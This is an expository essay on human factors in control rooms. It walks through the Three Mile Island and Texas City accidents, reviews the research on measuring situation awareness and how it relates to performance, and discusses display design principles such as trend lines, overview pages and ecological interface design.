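# Displays, Roles and Records in High-Stakes Decisions Under Uncertainty

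## How a control room turns data into action

In a control room, a small crew runs something too large, distant or dangerous to watch directly, such as a power station, a spacecraft in flight or a railway network. The crew works from instruments and screens, talks over telephones and radio, and often has to act before it has the full facts. Emergency operations centres work under similar conditions during a flood or a fire, as do clinical teams in intensive care, where staff rely on monitors to track much of what they cannot see inside the patient. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists have studied all these settings, asking how a display should present what the sensors measure, how people should divide the work, and what record they should keep of their decisions.

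Most such rooms use what engineers call supervisory control. Automatic equipment regulates the process from moment to moment, while human operators set its targets, monitor it and step in when it fails or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. In a nuclear plant, for example, operators can't see the reactor's water from the control room, so they infer its level from a gauge and turn a switch that sends a command to a valve in another building. They depend on equipment that can fail both to observe the plant and to act on it, and they have to detect those failures with other equipment that can also fail.

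### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Two weeks after the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, the US president appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate it. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical faults began the accident and that human errors in responding to them made it much worse.

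In a reactor of this type, water called the coolant carries heat from the core to the steam generators, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, the heat boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which contains both water and steam, regulates the coolant's pressure. The crew used the water level in this tank as a guide to how much water the whole system held. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

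At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the plant at 97 per cent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds. Without feedwater to remove its heat, the coolant got hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the fission. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as fission had, and the coolant had to carry that heat away.

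Pressure then fell, and at 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and the plant's drainage piping.

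Three emergency feedwater pumps had meanwhile started automatically. An operator noted at 14 seconds that they were running. He did not notice two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines, so no water could reach the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, but nobody knows why he missed the other.

Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were the two operators in the room when the first alarm sounded, and about a hundred more alarms followed within minutes. Faust later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Two minutes in, the falling pressure set off high-pressure injection, an emergency system that poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. This was the right response to a leak, but the level in the pressuriser was rising. The operators had been trained to keep the system from "going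 solid", or filling completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control. After about two and a half minutes of injection, Frederick shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

At five and a half minutes the coolant began turning to steam inside the reactor. The bubbles pushed water into the pressuriser and raised its level further. The crew relied mainly on this level to judge how much water the reactor held, so they drained off more while the reactor was already losing water. At eight minutes Faust found the closed feedwater valves and opened them. The delay in opening them had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

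From then on evidence of a leak kept arriving:

- At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor.
- At 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank that collected water from the relief valve.
- At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core, a consequence of the steam there.
- Shortly after 5:00 the four main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam along with the water.

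The operators feared the pumps would be damaged and, following their training, stopped two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. This ended the forced flow of water through the core.

At 6:22 someone finally closed a block valve, a backup to the relief valve. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. Supervisors declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00 and a general emergency at 7:24. The crew turned injection back on at about 7:20, stopped it after 18 minutes, and resumed it at 8:26. The water probably did not cover the core again until about 10:30. The President's Commission judged that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on anyone's physical health. The plant suffered very extensive damage, and the commissioners put the cost at between 1 and 2 billion dollars.

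### From sensor to record

A sensible response to a physical event depends on a chain of steps. A sensor measures something, and a display shows the measurement. A person notices it and works out what it means. That person's role determines whether they may act on it or must pass it on. An action follows, and some record of it remains for those who want to learn from it later. Every step caused problems at Three Mile Island. People who supervise AI systems depend on the same kind of chain, since they too must judge from indirect signals when to intervene.

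The relief-valve light was faulty from the first step, the choice of what to measure. According to the President's Commission, the light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve. It worked as designed, but the operators needed to know the valve's position and took the light to show it. Several other instruments went off their scales during the morning because nobody had designed them to follow an accident.

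Much of what the sensors did measure correctly was hard to find or hard to use. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Gauges showed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but water's boiling point depends on its pressure, and no instrument combined the two readings to show that the coolant was turning to steam. Operators had to work that out themselves while the alarms were going off. Alarms are a form of decision support, which is any display, forecast, alarm or advice that informs a decision a person still makes. These alarms gave little support because the crew couldn't suppress the trivial ones. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. Many alarms were lit even on ordinary days, and one shift supervisor testified that he had never known fewer than 52. After an incident in April 1978, an operator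 complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility changed nothing.

A better panel would not have been enough, though, because people also explained away correct readings that were in plain view. The pipe leading from the relief valve gets hot when the valve leaks, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered the pipe running at about 198°F, sometimes just over 200°F, in normal operation, because one valve or another always leaked slightly. He recalled readings of around 230°F that morning, which he attributed to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperatures reached 285°F. The crew lacked situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about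 4:45 and saw at once that something was odd, because he had never seen a very high pressuriser level together with low pressure, but he did not work out the cause either.

Role structure defines who watches what, who may speak to whom, who decides and who acts. Four men handled the first hours of the accident. Zewe was responsible for both of the plant's units, and the shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, was away overseeing maintenance when the alarms began. The plant had no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes, and workers who had closed the two emergency feedwater valves for a test two days earlier may never have reopened them. Gary Miller, the station manager, arrived just after 7:00, three hours into the accident. He took command and put separate people in charge of the operators, radiation, procedures, maintenance, and technical support and communications. This division was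 sensible, but the staff still did not understand the accident. At 11:38 the operators reopened the block valve and cut injection sharply to lower the pressure, which uncovered part of the core a second time. By then operators and supervisors crowded the room (US regulators later required separate support centres at nuclear plants), and face masks worn against airborne radioactivity made it hard for them to talk.

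The crew acted competently enough, and its actions would have been reasonable in a plant with too much water. The written procedures did little to correct the crew's mistaken belief. The procedure for a relief valve stuck open did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

Even the closing of that valve is hard to trace to a decision. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked about the valve in a telephone conference shortly after 6:00. Kunder did not know the answer and sent someone to find out, and word came back that it was shut. Frederick testified once that a supervisor coming onto the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that he and his colleagues had closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards who knew, decided and did what,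 and when. Closing the valve was the most useful act of the morning, but it lacks traceability, and the machine records also had gaps.

The President's Commission agreed that the Three Mile Island accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but unlike other investigations, it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. An earlier incident supports the Commission's view. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with injection. They avoided serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer urged in a memorandum that operators receive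 clear instructions on injection, but no such instructions reached them.

Two crews at two plants misread the same pattern in the same way, so the personal failings of either crew explain little. But because both crews had learned to watch the pressuriser level, the comparison does not show how much of the error came from the display and how much from the training. The commissioners believed that a few inexpensive changes to the control room would have helped significantly. That is an informed judgement about one accident, and experiments would be needed to measure how much each change would help.

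### Three kinds of uncertainty

The crew were uncertain about several different things, and a display that helps with one of them may not help with another.

Operators can be uncertain about the present state of the process. Shortly after 4:20, Frederick took a call from the auxiliary building, where an instrument showed more than six feet of water in the containment sump. He checked the control room computer and got the same reading, so he could be fairly confident of it, but he had no idea where the water was coming from. He recommended stopping the sump pumps to avoid sending possibly radioactive water out of the building. This was a careful decision, but it did not stop the leak. By about 8:00, Miller could tell from the radiation levels that some fuel was damaged, yet he later testified that he had not really believed the core had been substantially uncovered.

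Operators can be uncertain about what the process will do next even when every gauge is right. During licensing, the utility and the regulator agreed that hydrogen inside the containment building would not become significant for weeks, even after a break in a large pipe. On the day of the accident, a reaction between steam and the fuel's metal cladding produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to burn or explode. Other forecasts were too pessimistic. That weekend, some Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel was about to explode, but the President's Commission found that they were mistaken.

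Operators may also be uncertain whether an instrument is right. At 1:50 p.m. the people in the control room heard a thud, and a strip chart recorded a sudden pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch in the containment building. Burning hydrogen had caused both. Michael Ross, who was supervising the operators, examined the chart within a minute or two. Although the noise and the chart supported each other, he and his colleagues explained them separately, taking the noise for a ventilation damper slamming and writing off the spike as a possible instrument malfunction. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day.

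Believing every reading would also have misled them. That same morning an air sample from Goldsboro, across the river, appeared to contain radioactive iodine, and a state engineer mentioned the result at a press conference. A more sensitive analysis later found no iodine in the sample.

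## Situation awareness and how far it predicts performance

The operators at Three Mile Island had most of the readings they needed but misunderstood what they meant together. In 1995, Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published the best-known model for describing such failures. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

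At level 1, the operators had to notice the falling pressure, the rising water level in the pressuriser and the hot pipe behind the relief valve. At level 2, they had to work out from these signs that coolant was boiling inside the reactor and escaping through a valve that had stuck open. At level 3, they had to foresee that the water would drop below the top of the core unless someone shut the block valve and left the emergency injection running. They noticed most of the signs but misinterpreted them. They then failed at level 3 too, because they expected the system to fill up.

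Endsley treats awareness as a product, what a person knows at a given moment, and calls the work of acquiring it situation assessment. Other researchers doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues contrast her model with the "perceptual cycle" of Smith and Hancock (1995), in which expectations guide what people look for and what they find changes their expectations. The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island, who was not alarmed by a hot pipe because he expected one, fits the cycle fairly well. The disagreement also affects measurement, because researchers who treat awareness as a product ask operators what they know, while those who treat it as a process have to watch how operators search.

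In 1995, the psychologist John Flach warned that using loss of situation awareness to explain an accident can be circular. We infer from the crew's error that they had lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the error. To avoid this, researchers need to measure awareness without looking at the outcome, and then check whether it predicts the outcome.

### Measuring what an operator knows

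Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first interview experts and analyse the job to list what an operator needs to know. Operators then work in a simulation that freezes at a moment they cannot predict. The screens go blank, and the operators answer questions based on the list on a computer. For a reactor crew, these might be "What is the coolant pressure?", "Is the system losing water?" and "Will the core still be covered in ten minutes?", one for each level of situation awareness. The simulation then resumes, and the researchers later score the answers against the state of the simulation when it froze.

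In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask operators questions while they work, with their screens still on. Sometimes the person asking plays a colleague. Operators may put off a question until they have time to answer it, and the researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it took. The idea is that operators who know where to find a fact are aware of the situation in a useful sense, even if they haven't memorised it, and will answer faster than those who have to search.

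With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which Taylor introduced in 1990, operators rate themselves after the task. In its common ten-item form they give marks from 1 to 7 for the demands of the situation (three items), the attention they could supply (four items) and their understanding (three items). The score is:

understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator rates the three demand items 6, 6 and 5 during a flood of alarms, for a total of 17. The operator rates the supply items 6, 6, 4 and 2, for a total of 18, and the understanding items 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 12. The score is 12 − (17 − 18) = 13, on a scale from −14 to 46. On a quiet night the same operator might again rate understanding at 12, but demand at only 6 and supply at 20. The score would double to 12 − (6 − 20) = 26, although the operator understands the plant no better.

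SART is inexpensive and easy to use, but this example points to a weakness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, lists 38 measurement tools and finds little support for the validity of self-ratings. Most studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation. SART scores do correlate with workload, and self-rated awareness correlates with confidence. People who have just succeeded may also rate their awareness higher than it was, which would reintroduce the circularity Flach described. A crew that is sure of a wrong explanation, as the crew at Three Mile Island was, would presumably rate its own understanding highly.

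In the two remaining methods, SAGAT and SPAM, operators answer questions that have right answers. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies of these methods and their variants. She reported a sensitivity of 94 per cent for SAGAT and 64 per cent for SPAM. Sensitivity is the share of studies in which the measure detected a difference that the researchers expected, for instance between two displays or between novices and experts. She also found that SPAM disturbed the operators' work in 6 of the 15 studies that checked for this, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. Operators can postpone SPAM's questions until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when awareness is at its worst.

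The 94 per cent figure comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with proper freezes and enough participants. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure is 85.5 per cent. Both figures also depend on the researchers' expectations being correct. If a new display makes no difference to awareness, a measure that correctly finds no difference still counts as a miss when the researchers expected one.

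Endsley was also assessing a method she had invented. Salmon and colleagues remark that researchers tend to stay with methods they know, often ones they developed themselves, and to assume these are valid without testing them. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, but much of its evidence on SAGAT comes from Endsley's reviews, so it is only partly an independent check. There is little evidence for control rooms. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, a variant of SAGAT for that setting, had a sensitivity of 75 per cent over only four studies.

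### How closely awareness and performance go together

A measure can detect differences between displays and still be a poor predictor of who will do the job well. Endsley found SAGAT and SPAM equally predictive of performance and considered SAGAT highly predictive. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to how she reached that result in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*.

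She gave each paper a score of 1 if it contained at least one significant positive correlation between awareness and performance, 0.5 if its best correlation was only marginally significant, and 0 otherwise. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. When she averaged the size of the correlations, she included only the significant and marginal ones. She reasoned that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is reasonable, since a pilot's knowledge of the weather may have no bearing on how many enemy aircraft he shoots down. But she used the results to decide which pairs were relevant, which pushes the average up.

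Averaging only significant results can overstate a correlation, because chance alone can produce quite large correlations in a small study, and only larger ones count as significant. The papers in dispute had a median of 24 participants. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to pass the usual one-tailed test, so the average of significant results from such studies can't be lower than that, even if the true correlation is 0.1. Scoring papers has a similar problem, because a paper needs only one significant correlation to get full marks. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that, with 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. A typical paper reported three correlations, and the chance that at least one of them is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent. Most papers would therefore get full marks for a fairly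 modest relationship.

They then collected all 241 correlations from 38 of Endsley's 46 papers. Filtering by significance would remove 124 of them. Endsley's filtered figures averaged 0.46, but all 241 correlations averaged 0.29, and about 92 per cent of them were below 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, since 14 of the papers mentioned another 139 results without giving their size, mostly because they were not significant.

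This checked one author's method, using only the papers she had chosen. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) then carried out a full meta-analysis, searching the literature systematically and finding 678 effects in 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, and individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, assuming a straight-line relationship. The square of 0.26 is 0.068, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 58 per cent of the operators with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship. With Endsley's correlation of 0.46,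 awareness would account for about 21 per cent of the variation, and about 65 per cent of the operators with above-average awareness would perform above average.

The width of the range matters as much as the mean. At a correlation of 0.60, awareness would account for over a third of the variation in performance, and at −0.15 people with better awareness would do slightly worse. Some of this spread presumably comes from differences between tasks. In sport, studies found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much. Building awareness also takes time. Wellens (1993) observed in a command-and-control exercise that teams that spent too long building a picture of events could lose more by delaying other work than they gained.

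Poor measurement weakens any correlation, so situation awareness may be more closely related to performance than the observed correlations indicate. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores (how well the different questions agree with one another) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. If an awareness score has a reliability of 0.5 and performance is measured without error, an observed correlation of 0.26 implies a true one of about 0.37. That would still leave over 85 per cent of the variation in performance unexplained.

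A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (*Ergonomics*, 2026), combined 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found that awareness had a "moderately" positive association with task performance. This is compatible with the results of Bakdash and colleagues, since psychologists usually call a correlation of around 0.3 medium. Of the seven possible influences on awareness that the meta-analysis examined, the type of task had the strongest association with it. This is another reason to doubt that a result from a flight simulator will hold in an intensive care unit.

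A better awareness score is weak evidence of better performance, yet engineers often test new displays and automation by their effect on awareness alone. Bakdash and colleagues warn that an intervention that raises awareness may not meaningfully improve performance on the task. I would not read their average correlation as proof that such interventions fail, since a correlation between people's scores can't show what would happen if a new display raised everyone's awareness. Experimenters have to measure performance as well to find that out.

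### Awareness in teams

Most of these studies tested individuals, but crews run control rooms, and researchers disagree about what it means for a crew to be aware. Endsley proposed in 1995 that each member should have the awareness their responsibilities require. Where responsibilities overlap, members need the same knowledge, which is called shared situation awareness.

Neville Stanton, a British ergonomist, and his colleagues describe situation awareness as distributed across the whole system of people and equipment. In their account, different people are supposed to know different things, and some of the information is held in displays, logs and other tools. Nobody needs to know everything as long as each piece of information reaches whoever needs it in time, and one member can make up for what another has missed.

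Three Mile Island is a problem for both views. The men in the control room largely shared the mistaken belief that the reactor had too much water, so they would have scored highly on a measure of shared awareness based on agreement. The facts that pointed to a leak were spread across the staff and the instruments, but no one put them together. A gauge can store a reading, but somebody still has to comprehend it, and a theory of distributed awareness has to explain where in the system that happens.

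Situation awareness is also harder to measure in a team than in an individual. Salmon and colleagues reviewed 17 techniques for use in military and emergency command, where people work in several places at the same time. They wanted a method that could test everyone at once, cover both individuals and the team, and run in real time, because researchers cannot pause a field exercise and blank every screen. They judged the existing techniques inadequate and recommended using several together.

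Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, tried to avoid freezing the simulation by questioning fighter pilots afterwards. In the study, 39 qualified F/A-18 pilots flew simulated missions in groups of four, called flights, against computer-controlled enemies. The researchers varied how hard it was to stay aware of the situation by restricting the datalink, which passes tactical information between the aircraft and a controller on the ground. When it was off, the pilots had to exchange the same information by radio.

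After each mission, an instructor replayed the recording and paused at critical moments. The instructor established what each pilot had perceived, understood and expected about details such as an enemy's position, and scored each answer 1 if it was accurate enough for a well-informed decision and 0 otherwise. The four pilots' scores added up to a team score from 0 to 4 for each detail, and the average over all the details (about 73 per debrief) was the flight's index.

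| Datalink | Mean awareness index (0–4) | Own aircraft lost | Enemy aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 3.54 | 0.40 | 6.40 |
| Between aircraft only | 2.58 | 0.70 | 5.53 |
| Off | 1.72 | 0.97 | 5.57 |

Flights with higher awareness lost fewer aircraft, but the benefit shrank as awareness rose. With the datalink partly working, the fitted curve gives 0.93 fewer losses as the awareness index rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and 0.50 fewer as it rises from 2.5 to 3.0. The curve accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in losses when the datalink worked fully and 67 per cent when it worked partly. Mansikka and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations because they assumed a straight-line relationship. If the benefit levels off, studies of people who are already well informed will find little connection between awareness and performance.

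This idea is plausible, but the experiment tested it on only 15 flights. Each flight needed four pilots, so some of the 39 pilots must have flown in more than one. Part of the curve may also arise because a flight can't lose fewer than zero aircraft. With the datalink fully working, the average loss was already 0.40, which left little room for improvement. Awareness made a significant difference to the number of enemy aircraft shot down only when the datalink was fully working.

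The results also fit poorly with the division of situation awareness into three levels. In the middle condition, the flights' perception and comprehension scores correlated at 0.98, so they were close to a single measurement. When the researchers used all three levels to predict losses, only perception entered the final equation. With the datalink off, every flight scored zero for projection, yet these flights shot down as many enemies as those with a partial datalink. The pilots' standard tactics may have worked without much projection, or the interviews may have missed projection that took place.

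A more basic problem is that the instructors knew how each mission had ended before they scored anyone's awareness. The pilots could also replay the recording before answering. An instructor who has watched a pilot get shot down may doubt that the pilot understood the situation, and any such bias would strengthen the correlation. SAGAT avoids this problem because operators answer before anyone knows the result.

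### Could the theory be wrong?

Flach's objection that the concept is circular is therefore fair for some measures of awareness and weak for others. Endsley's general defence is that awareness, decisions and performance are separate stages. A person may understand a situation and choose badly, or misunderstand it and be lucky, so awareness raises the chance of good performance without guaranteeing it. The data support this separation, because the correlation between awareness and performance is far below the value near 1 expected if awareness were only another name for good performance. But such a low correlation also weakens her stronger claim that awareness is critical to performance.

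Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, criticised the concept more broadly in 2004. According to Mansikka and colleagues' summary, they called situation awareness a "folk model", an everyday notion presented as science, and argued that no evidence could refute the theory. They thought researchers should instead study specific, measurable components such as perception, long-term memory and decision-making.

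Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, defended situation awareness by taking its growing use in theory and practice as a sign of its viability. That use is a reasonable argument for keeping the term as a convenient label, but it doesn't answer Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that situation awareness is a folk model, because folk models can also be widely used.

Endsley points out that only some awareness is relevant to a given task. She is surely right, but if researchers decide what was relevant after seeing which correlations came out significant, no result can count against the theory. They can avoid this by stating beforehand which awareness is relevant and what it should predict. For example, a team testing a new reactor display could predict that operators who correctly answer "Is the system losing water?" during a freeze will leave the emergency injection running more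 often than those who answer incorrectly. If a large enough group of operators showed no such difference, the theory would have failed the test.

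## What an operator's screen and alarms reveal or hide

Operators get most readings from a workstation display, a screen that one specialist uses for detailed work. The display's designer decides which readings to show and in what form. For example, the designer chooses whether a valve symbol shows the control system's command or the valve's actual position, whether a level appears as a number or as a line over time, and whether two related figures appear on the same page.

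### Commands, states and trends

The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Commands are easy to display because the control system already has them. To show a valve's position, engineers have to fit a sensor, such as a switch that the valve's stem touches on closing. Command and position match as long as the equipment works, so operators can rely on a command light for years without noticing the difference. A better display shows both and marks any disagreement. Position sensors can fail too, so operators also need other evidence, such as the flow in the pipe beyond the valve.

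A similar fault contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, on 24 July 1994. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A thunderstorm had upset the plant, and staff had shut down several units but kept the catalytic cracking unit running. Pumps kept feeding flammable liquid into a vessel with a closed outlet. When the vessel filled, liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas away for burning. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

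A correct value can also be hard to interpret. A tank that is 80 per cent full may be filling, emptying or steady, and an operator who sees only the number has to remember earlier readings to know which. A trend line, which plots the measurement over time, shows the direction of change and makes it easier to project what comes next. Units matter too. Bowden (2014), in *Influences of Display Design and Task Management Strategy on Situation Awareness*, quotes the official report on an explosion at Bayer CropScience's chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia, where the old control system gave the level in a vessel as a percentage and its replacement gave it in gallons. Gallons are convenient for calculation, but an operator has to remember the vessel's capacity to know how close it is to overflowing.

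Such changes are one reason for design standards. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets common rules for every control screen at Fermilab, the American particle accelerator laboratory, regardless of who writes it or when. The rules are meant to spare operators needless differences that make screens harder to use and lengthen training.

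### Texas City, 23 March 2005

A trend line is only as accurate as the sensor behind it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how a crew at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while the display showed the level falling for three hours.

The crew was restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. The tower separated a liquid hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate into light and heavy parts, and the heavy part left through a valve at the bottom. The level sensor covered only a five-foot span within the lowest nine feet. The written procedure called for filling the tower halfway up this span, but operators usually went well beyond that because, in their experience, the level dropped during a startup, and if liquid stopped flowing from the bottom, the furnace that heated it would shut down.

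The night shift filled the tower until the sensor read 99 per cent, but the liquid had reached 13 feet, well above the sensor's range. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. Nobody noticed that a separate backup alarm, set at about 8 feet, did not sound.

The day shift's board operator, who ran the unit from screens some 500 feet away, resumed pumping at 9:51. After a rushed conversation about which storage tanks were full, he believed that he should not send heavy raffinate to storage, so he kept the bottom valve shut. By 10:10 raffinate was entering at 20,000 barrels a day. The screen showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but probably nothing was. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigators later calculated how high the liquid had risen:

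| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The level sensor was miscalibrated. The board operator saw its reading fall and trusted it, because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A steady reading might have puzzled him more. He also took the backup alarm's silence as confirmation. The tower had a sight glass, a window for checking the level, but it had been too dirty to read for several years.

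At 12:41 the pressure rose because the liquid was compressing the nitrogen left in the tower. The crew put this down to overheating, released some of the pressure and turned down the furnace. The board operator, by now worried that no heavy raffinate was leaving, began to open the bottom valve. Hot liquid started to flow out at 12:59 and passed through a heat exchanger, where it warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14. They poured through the relief valves into a drum whose stack was open to the air, and a geyser about 20 feet high shot out of the stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion, at about 1:20, killed 15 people and injured 180.

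The board operator could have detected the overfilling without a level sensor by comparing inflow with outflow. The control system showed the two on separate pages and did not calculate the difference, which engineers call a material balance. Even with the false outflow figure, the surplus was 15,900 barrels a day, or roughly 2,000 barrels over three hours. A graph of the accumulated surplus would have risen all morning while the level reading fell.

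The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the separate pages made it harder for the operator to recognise that he had to send liquid to storage. That is plausible, but he later said he had known that the bottom valve was shut, so he had the most important fact about the outflow. He lacked a reason to doubt a level reading that was behaving as he expected. We cannot tell from one accident whether a combined page would have given him that reason.

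He also had little time to look for one. He controlled three units alone, and BP had estimated that this took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all three were running steadily. A startup needs far more manual control. A 2001 review at the refinery had called for two board operators at any planned startup, but managers did not apply this to the raffinate section. The supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and no one with experience of the unit replaced him. A second operator would have seen the same wrong level, but might have had time to compare the flows.

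### Seeing a plant through a keyhole

David Woods, an American researcher on human error, and his colleagues call a more general form of this problem the keyhole effect. A control system may hold thousands of pages about a plant, but its operators can see only a few at once, like someone looking into a large room through a keyhole. On an old panel, every instrument had a fixed place, and an operator walking past might notice an odd reading by chance. On a computer, operators have to call up the right page, so they often need to suspect a problem before they can see the evidence for it. They also have to remember figures from one page to the next. At the Bayer plant, operators moved between several screens to start a reaction or investigate an alarm. This reduced their awareness and slowed their responses, according to the accident report that Bowden quotes.

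In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000), Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns studied how operators cope with large amounts of information. They observed operators during normal running at two nuclear plants with different control rooms. At any given time, some indications were unusual for harmless reasons, such as maintenance. The hard part of monitoring was deciding which unusual indications to pursue, rather than staying alert for a faint sign of trouble on a quiet panel.

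The operators dealt with this by adapting the equipment. They might change an alarm's threshold so that it sounded when a slow process reached a point they cared about, or leave a chart recorder's door open as a reminder to watch it. To monitor a plant this way, an operator has to know what it is doing well enough to decide what to look at. A tidy new display can make the work harder if it leaves no room for such improvised reminders.

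Designers try to widen the keyhole with an overview page, which may sit on the operator's desk or on a wall display. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1*, describes a typical hierarchy of four levels, with the whole plant at the top and single components at the bottom. He compared three prototype overviews with 48 experienced operators, who had to spot deviations in a simulated crude oil process while doing a second task:

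- **Calm Water** was blank as long as everything was normal. When a measurement deviated, a coloured tag appeared, and it sat further from the centre line the larger the deviation.
- **Heat Map** used colours to show both the present and the past condition of each measurement.
- **Visual Thesaurus** used differently shaped gauges with coloured outlines.

Operators detected deviations most accurately with Calm Water, and most of them preferred it. With Visual Thesaurus they were slowest and reported the highest workload, but it had some advantage for understanding the state of the plant, and their understanding improved between the first trial and the second. So the best overview for noticing a problem may not be the best for understanding it. The sessions lasted only about two hours, including training, so the drawbacks of Visual Thesaurus might fade with practice. Vargas compared the three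 overviews only with one another, so his results do not show how much any of them would help an operator who had no overview.

### Drawing the physical limits of a process

An overview can bring readings together and still leave operators to work out how they are related. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in the early 1990s, tries to show those relations on the screen. Analysts first list what operators need to know by describing the plant at several levels, from its overall purpose, through the balances of mass and energy it must maintain, down to individual pumps and valves. They then choose graphics that let operators see the important relations instead of calculating them.

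A display for a simple tank might show inflow as a bar along the top and outflow as a bar along the bottom, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and slants when more liquid enters than leaves. Liquid can't vanish, so if the line shows a surplus while the level reading falls, either the tank is leaking or one of the sensors is wrong. At Texas City, the line would have slanted sharply while the level reading fell. This would have shown that the readings could not all be right, though not which sensor was faulty.

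The main argument for this approach is that it should reveal faults no one foresaw. Engineers usually decide what to display by listing the events they expect and asking what an operator would need in each, so an event missing from the list may leave no clear sign on the screen. A display built on mass and energy balances avoids relying on such a list, because the balances hold whatever goes wrong. The drawback is that it needs enough sensors to calculate the balances, and a single bad sensor can make a healthy plant appear to violate them.

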